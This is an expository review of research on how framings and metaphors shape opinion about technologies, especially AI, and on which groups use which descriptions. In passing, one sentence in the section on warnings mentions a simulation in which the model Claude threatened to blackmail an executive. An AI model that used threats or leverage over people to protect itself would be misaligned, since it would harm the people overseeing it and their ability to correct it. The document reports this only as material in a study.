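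"Metaphorical words" in the table means figurative language, such as describing the euro crisis with phrases like "under fire" and "casualties". "Metaphorical concepts" means texts organised around a comparison, with or without figurative language. For example, an election story about who is ahead treats politics as a race even if it never uses the word "race". Such a story also contains different information from a story about policy, so its larger effect may come from the content rather than the comparison. A slogan like "Frankenfood" is hard to classify because it is a single word, but campaigners used it alongside a fuller argument about companies and regulators.

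Metaphors changed beliefs, such as how threatening a problem seemed (0.29), more than attitudes, such as support for a policy (0.10). They had no reliable effect on what people intended to do, and none of the 91 experiments measured what people did in politics.

Experiments on framing in general have found larger effects than experiments on metaphors. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 political experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Part of the difference is probably that many framing experiments give each group a different argument, whereas a metaphor experiment may change only a word or two.

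Researchers may also be more likely to publish positive results, which would make the averages too high. In Brugman's collection, experiments from journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those in dissertations, books and conference papers, though the difference could be due to chance. Preregistration helps because researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so readers can see if they leave out a disappointing test. *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, a systematic review from 2025, therefore reports every preregistered result.

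A large recent experiment also found that framing had little effect on policy preferences. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, some participants read a text about free speech and others a text about government regulation before judging offensive posts. Both texts made the posts seem very slightly less offensive. They hardly changed what participants wanted done about the posts, and only one of the many effects on those preferences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

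Inattention, by contrast, makes framing look weaker than it is. If 30 percent of participants don't read the text, an effect of 10 points among the readers will show up as 7. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) proposes a way to correct for this when a survey includes at least three questions that check whether people are paying attention. It applies the method to a version of a 1997 experiment by Thomas Nelson and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to allow a Ku Klux Klan rally when the news presented it as a matter of free speech than when it stressed public order. The corrected figure estimates the effect on attentive readers, but the uncorrected one may be a better guide to politics, since most people skim the news too.

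### Modified food, nanotubes and nuclear power

A few experiments have tested framings of the technologies themselves. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies*, Druckman and Bolsen studied opinions about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that might improve solar panels but might also harm people's health. They interviewed Illinois voters leaving polling stations in 2008 and questioned some of them again later.

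Druckman and Bolsen had some voters read that the important thing about nanotubes was their effect on the cost and supply of energy, and others read that it was their effect on health. For some of them, the argument included a scientific finding, such as that nanotubes could double the efficiency of solar cells or that mice injected with them had reacted as they do to asbestos. The findings made the arguments little more persuasive. Factual information in general influenced opinions no more than background factors such as people's values did.

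People who had already formed a clear opinion also judged later facts by it, rating facts that supported their view as stronger and tending to read neutral facts as support. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it could explain why optimists and pessimists both felt vindicated by the accident at Three Mile Island. But the second interviews soon followed the first, so they cannot show that first impressions last for decades. American opinion on nuclear power has moved a long way in both directions since the 1970s.

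Comparing a new technology with something natural can increase support for it. In a study from Brugman's collection, Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon (2015) asked people in Britain about geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate on a large scale). Those who read that the techniques resembled natural processes were more supportive than those who read a plain description. Companies similarly promoted modified crops by presenting genetic engineering as an extension of ordinary breeding.

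An American experiment on nuclear energy tested the effect of telling people that politics influences science. Participants who read this warning were not persuaded by an argument about the environmental benefits of reactors, even when it cited a scientific consensus. But an argument about health risks, combined with the same warning, reduced support for nuclear energy and made people more anxious. If doubt about experts has this effect more widely, the industry may find it harder to reassure people when a regulator loses its reputation for independence.

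### Hearing both sides and the passage of time

Most experiments let people hear only one side, but in politics opponents usually answer. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the effect of competing arguments in 2007, using arguments about limiting urban growth and about a rally by a hate group. Some participants read a single argument, while others read a mixture from both sides. An argument that other people had rated as strong usually changed opinions when participants read it alone. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. Repeating a weak argument did not make it more persuasive, and a weak argument could backfire when it appeared next to a strong one.

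In Amsalem and Zoizner's larger collection of experiments, framing had only small effects when people heard competing frames, which supports the main result. However, Chong and Druckman identified strong arguments by asking people which ones they found effective, so it is hard to predict which argument will be strong before testing it.

The order of the arguments matters too. In the experiments in Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), opposing messages cancelled out when people read them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who were asked to judge each message as they read it formed firmer opinions and kept them. In Chong and Druckman's *Counter-Framing Effects*, people who were motivated to form strong opinions also tended to defend them against a later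 reply.

These effects may fade partly because participants in experiments usually read only what the researcher gives them. In a study of health care policy that ran over several weeks, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let some participants choose their own articles. These participants kept the opinions they had formed from the first framing and rejected later framings. Repeating the first framing several times had a similar effect. An early description may therefore last longest among people who follow an issue closely and pick sources they agree with.

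Participants may also have heard a framing before the experiment. Almost every American adult has heard both that reactors are dangerous and that they produce clean power, so repeating either claim in an experiment may have no effect, even if the claim changed many minds when it was new. On an unfamiliar subject such as nanotubes, a framing may have a large effect that would soon disappear as people heard competing arguments.

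### From individual opinions to laws

Nearly all these experiments test whether a description changes public opinion, which is only one of the six links between a description and a lasting institution. A framing that moves the average voter by four points for a week might still influence a law in other ways, some of which researchers have tested much better than others.

Framing may also affect officials. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended heavily on whether the problem described outcomes as gains or losses, as it had for ordinary people in Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri (2019) found similar effects among staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry, although discussion with colleagues reduced some of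 the biases.

These experiments show that expertise and responsibility don't make people immune to wording. But they tested descriptions of outcomes as gains or losses, rather than metaphors for a technology, and the participants weren't writing laws. In practice, officials also hear competing descriptions from lawyers, lobbyists and colleagues, which should weaken the effect of any one description.

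A small change in public opinion can also matter if legislators notice it. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a randomly chosen group of state legislators. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. This is direct evidence that opinion can affect a vote, at least when legislators had been unsure what voters thought. It suggests that a framing could influence a law by changing a poll, even if the change in opinion later faded.

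The effects of repetition are harder to study. Most participants in experiments read a metaphor once, but people may hear the same one for years. Thibodeau and Boroditsky note that metaphors outside the laboratory can be extended and repeated, which may make their effects larger. Brugman's average does not show whether this is so, because it includes only the first exposure in each experiment.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) is the closest test of long exposure. In this field experiment during the 2024 American elections, researchers encouraged young adults to follow progressive creators on social media for several months and paid some of them to keep watching. The paid participants moved towards more liberal policy positions, so sustained exposure can change opinions outside a laboratory. But the videos also contained facts, arguments and personalities that viewers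 came to trust, so the experiment does not show how much of the change came from framing.

The way an issue is described can also change which institution handles it. Baumgartner and Jones's records of congressional hearings are consistent with this, but they are historical evidence, not the results of a randomized experiment.

The wording of a statute works differently because it applies whether or not people find it persuasive. The European definition of a genetically modified organism binds companies that reject the idea behind it, and in 2018 judges applied it to gene editing, which did not exist when officials wrote the definition. Chong and Druckman measured how framing effects fade, but a legal definition stays in force until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.

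Researchers cannot randomly assign statutes to countries, so the evidence on how framing affects law comes from legal records and comparisons between countries. In those records, framing most clearly affects what a rule covers and what triggers it. Europe, for example, requires labels on oil made from genetically modified crops even when the oil contains no modified DNA. A survey experiment that measures support for "stricter regulation" would miss such effects, because two equally popular laws can define the same technology differently.

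## Experiments on how AI is described

Critics often object to describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinates". They worry that this wording leads people to overestimate the technology and support the wrong policies. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans with no training in computer science online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses.

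Most participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from real articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that services such as Netflix use. The researchers prepared two versions of each set of excerpts. One version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed.

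Human-like wording made little or no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it and whether safety testing works. For 12 of them, the combined results favoured no meaningful effect. The result was inconclusive for the other, whether AI would match human teachers. The evidence on language models alone was weaker, and favoured no effect for seven outcomes.

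An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect either because there is none or because the sample is too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is an effect with how likely they are if there is none. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as they are if it has one.

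The experiment's main weakness is that participants had already been exposed to human-like descriptions of AI. Almost 90 percent had used a chatbot, and most had probably seen such descriptions many times, so the experiment can't show what effect years of such language have had.

### Warnings about AI

A fifth group of 97 people read warnings instead. Their packet compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons, and described the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears and a simulation in which the AI model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, these readers took a less favourable view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, although much of the packet was about that danger.

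These figures compare the same 97 people before and after reading, without a control group. The question about society was identical both times, so some people may have guessed what answer the researchers expected. The safety-testing questions changed the second time, which could explain part of the drop. The nuclear comparison was only a small part of the packet, so its own effect is unknown.

The policy effect of lower confidence in safety testing is unclear. Some readers might want a stricter regulator, while others might decide that regulation is pointless, as the "runaway" package sometimes implied about nuclear power.

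An earlier experiment by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen (2025) did have a control group. It took place in May 2024 with about 3,000 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of roughly 400 words. One version of the article described how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other covered the same subjects but stressed the risks. The control group read only a short definition of AI.

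On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits made people's expectations of AI 0.40 points more favourable, and the article on risks made them 0.80 points less favourable. The risk article also reduced support for developing AI further and trust in science generally. But each article contained many arguments, so the experiment can't show which ones changed people's views. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not apply that rule to the control group, so the remaining article readers may have been more attentive than the control group to begin with.

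Shorter messages have had much smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment that tested the "social progress" and "Pandora's box" framings on 1,936 Americans, using one sentence for each. Participants read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the warning, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Support differed significantly between the hopeful and warning groups, but neither group differed significantly from the one that read neither sentence.

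Pictures of friendly or menacing machines had no clear effect by themselves, but they did affect support when combined with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence beside images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning beside images from *The Terminator* and an *Avengers* film.

Everyone in this experiment, including the control group, had first read that AI is sometimes described as computers "being able to think for themselves", so there was no group without a human-like description. The length of the texts probably explains part of the difference from the 2024 results, but chatbots also became widely available between the two surveys.

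### Takeover or bias

Some organisations test framings to recommend them to others. The FrameWorks Institute is an American nonprofit that helps campaigning organisations communicate about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then to add that it isn't conscious like a human. FrameWorks wanted people to notice how AI can reproduce discrimination and to support AI "for the public interest", so it judged each message by whether it moved people towards those views.

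In focus groups and interviews, some people began by saying that AI thinks for itself and could take over. After hearing AI defined as having no consciousness, they seemed reassured and spoke of it as something humans could control. When the focus groups then heard examples of biased AI in policing, child welfare and health insurance, they turned from discussing existential threats to discussing how to prevent everyday harm. People did not learn from the definition alone that AI could be biased.

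The evidence for the reassuring effect is limited. It comes from six focus groups with 36 people in total, short interviews with 100 people, and an online pilot with 250. In the pilot, 21 percent of participants said that reading a definition had changed their understanding of AI.

The FrameWorks Institute also ran a much larger survey experiment with 7,867 people, but it mainly tested messages about bias and did not ask about a takeover. The published effects were about 2 to 7 points on a 100-point scale. For example, belief that biased generative AI causes harm was only 1.75 points higher among people who read that AI "echoes" society's biases than among people who read nothing. The difference rose to 6.5 points with a second version, which kept the metaphor but added that powerful people have most of the control. The added claim seems to have mattered more than the metaphor.

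With 32 messages and several outcomes, some differences would probably be statistically significant by chance. The survey ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so it began before ChatGPT's release and ended three years before FrameWorks published its advice. FrameWorks asked about support for specific rules, including a new federal commission for AI, but its published graphs cover only beliefs.

If the definition works as FrameWorks believes, people who come to see AI as flawed pattern-finding may support audits for discrimination but see less need for a regulator that can stop a dangerous system before humans lose control of it. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover is a real danger would consider the second effect harmful, though FrameWorks treats fear of a takeover as a distraction. FrameWorks also warns that the definition could make AI seem objective and free of error.

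The FrameWorks result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding. Their human-like wording only hinted that AI might have a mind, while the FrameWorks definition explicitly denied it. Readers may respond to a direct claim even if they overlook a hint.

### Beliefs move more than support for rules

People can become more worried about AI without wanting a new law. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) measured changes in both worry about AI and support for new laws among 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. A control group read neither.

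Both texts strongly affected what people believed about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It rose by 5.4 points after the negative text and fell by 4.2 after the positive one, though the fall was not statistically significant. Whether the text cited a scientist or a news article made little difference.

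Palm and colleagues found a similar gap. The table shows each change as a fraction of the full answer scale, so that the two experiments can be roughly compared.

| Message | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits (Palm and colleagues) | 7% more favourable | No significant change |
| Risks (Palm and colleagues) | 13% less favourable | Up 3.5% |
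| Environmental benefits (Brodeur and colleagues) | 10% more favourable | Down 2%, not significant |
| Environmental costs (Brodeur and colleagues) | 15% less favourable | Up 3% |

In both experiments, warnings changed support for regulation at most about a quarter as much as they changed beliefs. Brodeur and colleagues tested for change in only one direction. With the more usual two-sided test, the increase in support for regulation would narrowly miss statistical significance.

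The positive environmental text was about buildings and the negative one was about AI in general, so they were not exact opposites. This may explain why the positive text had a larger effect on a different policy, raising support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Heating and cooling are a large part of a building's energy use. A message may affect policy opinions most when it concerns exactly what the policy would pay for or restrict.

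Changing the facts of a proposal can have an even larger effect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public to imagine working for a technology company that had built an AI model they believed to have subjective experience. When given no further details, 42 percent supported the project. Support was 48 percent when the description included safeguards, but only 21 percent when it said there were none. About 250 people read each version, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the scenario was hypothetical, and a lack of safeguards is a reason to oppose a project rather than a new way of describing it.

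### Political speeches, petitions and the passage of time

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied messages more like those in an election campaign. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about the effects of AI and automation on jobs. The statement was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and each version promised matching policies.

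Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement mostly affected people who started with the opposite view, so the statements brought opinions closer together. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies, though these increases were of borderline statistical significance. Participants could not continue until they correctly answered questions about the statement, so a real speech, which listeners can ignore, may have weaker effects.

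The researchers also asked whether people would sign a petition on the website Change.org, and 45 percent of the control group said yes. Willingness was about 3 points lower among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect, so Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation is too broad. Only about 3 percent of all participants actually signed a petition, and the researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read.

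A couple of months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have noticed if the original 6.7-point effect had persisted, but could have missed a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, which may have outweighed the influence of a single statement. Still, the result is consistent with other framing experiments, in which effects also faded.

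### An AI arms race

The phrase "arms race" describes AI development as a military contest between countries. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, tested arguments about such a race in a survey of 2,000 Americans carried out in 2018. Every participant first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

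- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a senior security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, but did not significantly increase support for cooperating with China. The article quoting Hawking gave the same warning but had no clear effect, so the Musk result may have depended on the speaker or the quotation, or been partly due to chance.

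All participants had just read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment tested different responses to the race and can't show the effect of the phrase itself. Many participants also saw no conflict between the two policies. Of those who wanted cooperation, 29 percent also wanted more military investment, even though participants were told that each policy had a downside.

### Choosing between rules

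Asking whether people support "regulation" reveals little about what kind they want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, addressed this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared pairs of proposed rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in three ways:

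| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting people from AI harms, or strengthening innovation |
| Author | Government authorities, or technology firms |
| Level | National, or international |

A proposal's purpose affected participants' choices most. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. In some pairs both proposals had the same purpose, which pulls both figures towards 50. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, the results imply that participants chose safety about 60 percent of the time. The preferences for government authorship and for international rules were only about a quarter as large.

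Results also varied by country. The preference for safety was clear everywhere except China, where respondents leaned towards safety but the result was not statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. People in China preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference about the level at which rules are made. An international body would therefore have less obvious public support in the two countries with the most powerful AI industries. Support for international rules was stronger for war than for work or policing.

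Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules matching these preferences are more likely to last. Their survey can't test that, because it measured opinion only once and followed no real institution. The survey also made safety fairly easy to support, because "people's safety against AI harms" sounds appealing and the proposals did not mention drawbacks such as higher prices or slower medical research. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, which could matter if officials have similar views.

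### Emails to American legislators

Almost all of these experiments tested members of the public rather than legislators, who can create institutions. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), a field experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, is the exception. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators and invite them to an online seminar. Some emails told a story, such as one about the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank.

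Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether recipients clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the seminar. Stories increased engagement by 30 percent compared with the basic email, about as much as expert information did. Emails about ethical and social problems worked as well in both parties as emails about economic and international competition. Engagement was higher in states that had not yet passed any AI laws.

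A click shows some interest, but not support for a bill. The 30 percent is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 recipients had responded to the basic email, 13 would have responded to a story. Staff may have read many of the emails. The experiment also took place about a year before ChatGPT was released, and legislators now receive many more messages about AI, which could make it harder for any single story to get their attention.

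Public discussion may influence officials differently from a direct email. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied economic, geopolitical and ethical framings in American AI policy and found that the public influenced policymakers' attention only when it discussed AI's economic side. If that still holds, a message could make voters more concerned about the ethics of AI without changing what legislators work on.

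An experiment that combined these methods would be more useful for designing institutions. Researchers could randomly assign legislators to descriptions of AI as a weapon, an ordinary product or a technology that may escape control, then ask them to choose between institutions with different powers and budgets. Repeating the questions months later would show whether any effect on their choices had lasted.

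## Who describes AI in which terms

Matthijs Maas's list of 55 analogies for AI, published by the Institute for Law & AI, includes a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, a judge and the new electricity. Some describe what AI is or how it works, while others describe how people use it or what harm it may do. Maas collected them to show their variety and did not count how often people use each one. The list leaves out "race", probably because that metaphor describes competition between developers rather than AI itself.

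Six broader descriptions stand out in current arguments about what governments should do.

### Six descriptions and who uses them

American politicians from both parties describe AI as **a race between nations**, chiefly the United States and China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing from May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Many AI companies and defence contractors describe AI the same way, and they usually ask for faster construction of data centres, more military spending on AI and fewer rules. Some also want to stop China from buying advanced chips.

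Security experts often describe AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers at RAND, a think tank with close military ties, made a nuclear comparison in 2025. They compared nuclear technology to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. The comparison can support opposite policies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both a congressional commission that wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI and writers who want an international monopoly on advanced AI research, similar to the one Baruch proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

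Lawyers for injured users describe AI as **a product to be tested**. On this view, companies should test AI before selling it and pay for harm caused by defects. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI under product liability law after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product, but did not extend this to the ideas expressed in its conversations. Some companies accept a narrower version of this view. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes an IBM executive who asked senators in 2023 for rules on specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself".

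The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as **an ordinary technology**. In an April 2025 essay, they argued that it will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and businesses take time to adopt new tools. An ordinary technology in this sense can still be important, since electricity transformed almost every industry. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse instead of restricting who can build powerful AI.

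Other researchers warn of **a possible loss of human control**. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most extreme version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this view, AI differs from nuclear weapons because it would pursue harmful goals even if nobody wanted it to. Proposed remedies range from joint American and Chinese safety research to a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced systems. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that such warnings draw attention and regulation away from present harms, such as workplace surveillance.

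People who live near data centres increasingly describe AI as **a burden on local communities**, because of noise, water use and electricity bills. They want local governments to refuse permits, or companies to pay more of the costs. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres nationwide (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026, *Meeting the Coming Wave*). Sanders had warned a few months earlier that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, so local complaints were probably not the only reason for the bill.

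### Counts of news articles and speeches

News outlets were already describing AI as an international competition before ChatGPT. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four framings: international competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. In 2020 the competition framing appeared about as often as the other three combined. The killer robots framing had been almost as common in 2015 but was the rarest of the four by 2020. The gold rush framing peaked in 2018 as a share of articles about AI. CSET suggests that specialist foreign policy publications adopted harsher language between 2012 and 2015 and may have influenced general newspapers.

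The competition framing was the most common of the four, but it was rare in AI coverage as a whole. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of these framings, and many were plain financial reporting. As with "Frankenfood", some of the articles counted may have criticised the framing.

More recent coverage varies by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the moral of each of 12,924 articles that 12 English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. About two-thirds of the articles were about AI, and the rest were for comparison. The morals of North American articles about AI more often concerned scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, while articles from China, India and the Middle East put more emphasis on progress and cooperation.

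However, North American news is more negative in general. North American articles about AI had an estimated 33 percent chance of being negative, compared with 41 percent for North American articles on other subjects and 13 to 15 percent for AI articles elsewhere. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the difference in how often AI stories had a cautionary moral fell from 15 percentage points to 5. This adjustment may go too far, since an article can be negative because it warns about AI. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing, and it provides no evidence that North American journalists were harder on AI than on everything else.

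Politicians mostly want to promote AI, at least when they discuss its effects on work. Chueri and Törnberg analysed 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. These were the responses that speakers proposed:

| Response to AI's effects on work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investment and support for adoption | 55% |
| Regulation and restriction | 22% |
| Training | 21% |
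| Compensation for workers | 2% |

Radical-left parties supported restriction most strongly. Radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right in favour of adoption, although workers at risk of automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Parties in government were more optimistic than those in opposition. Speeches about AI and work still made up less than 1 percent of the total in 2026. The study did not count descriptions of AI as a weapon or a local nuisance.

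In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of news articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found recurring disagreements over whether AI's abilities are designed or emerge during training, whether AI is more like a tool or a mind, and whether developers should speed up or slow down. The last disagreement most clearly separates the race description from the loss-of-control description. Someone who considers AI an ordinary technology may see little need for developers to do either.

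### Companies, officials and campaigners

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, compared how different groups talk about AI. The sample contained 300,000 words from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, many of them from committee meetings. Technology companies consistently described AI development as a race, while civil servants described it as a journey. Campaigners and academics used various metaphors, including war, ecosystems and construction.

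Stone argues that this mixture puts campaigners at a disadvantage. They often use the language of war without naming an enemy, so people may imagine a hostile foreign country and conclude that their own companies need to win. This is plausible, but Stone did not test it. The year-long project, carried out with Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, divided its sample among three political systems and several groups of speakers, so some groups' samples may have been small. Its "public" were people who commented on the political proceedings on social media, who may differ greatly from the general population. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) later set out 49 categories to make this kind of analysis more consistent, but researchers still have to judge which category a phrase belongs to.

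People who describe AI development as a race may also support safety rules. Stone quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who told senators in 2023 that "testing and auditing should happen at regular checkpoints" as companies race to be first. Stone objects that such rules make the race fairer but do not address whether anyone should be running it.

### Metaphors from the American public

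Most people describe AI in less dramatic terms. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 12 months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and analysed 11,790 of them. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers then combined the groups into 20 main metaphors. These are some of them:

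| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The share of metaphors that portrayed AI as human-like rose by about a third. The metaphors also came to portray AI as warmer but slightly less competent. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, while those who called it a thief trusted it less.

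Participants had to give a metaphor for how AI works, so their answers probably reflect their experience of using chatbots better than their opinions about the industry. This may explain why the metaphors grew friendlier while many Americans were worried about AI. Someone worried about a data centre might still answer "a search engine", so these results do not show how many Americans think of AI as a race or a local burden.

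### Is there really a race with China?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, disputes that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors presents two kinds of evidence for his view in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

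Describing AI development as a race with China has often served the people who do it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Since then, companies have cited China when asking for military contracts, lighter regulation and permission to train AI on copyrighted work. They also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

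The other evidence comes from Chinese policy. China's main national AI strategy does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which is close to describing it as an ordinary technology. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a large state project to build AGI would require.

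This evidence has limits. A company can benefit from a claim that is true, and Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. A secret programme would also not appear in published plans.

Those who believe the competition is real stress what China could do with a lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that authoritarian governments could use advanced AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. It also argues that such governments are more likely to hide failures, which would raise the risk of a catastrophic accident. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* points to cheap, openly available Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which it says are drawing other countries towards Beijing. The historian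 Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, agrees that the competition is real but describes it as two contests with different rules and stakes.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. There is good evidence that the United States and China compete for customers, influence and military advantages, but much weaker public evidence that the Chinese state is leading a sprint to superintelligence. The difference matters for safety because a government competing for customers can accept a delay for testing more easily than one that expects the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel forced to race if Americans insist that a race is already under way.

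### Public concern and trust

Americans worry especially about jobs, which none of the six descriptions is mainly about. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that, on average across several polls, about three-quarters of adults fear AI will cause job losses. This concern has often ranked above product safety and national security. Brookings also reports that American opinion of AI became much more negative in the year to June 2026 and is far more negative than opinion in other countries.

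In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

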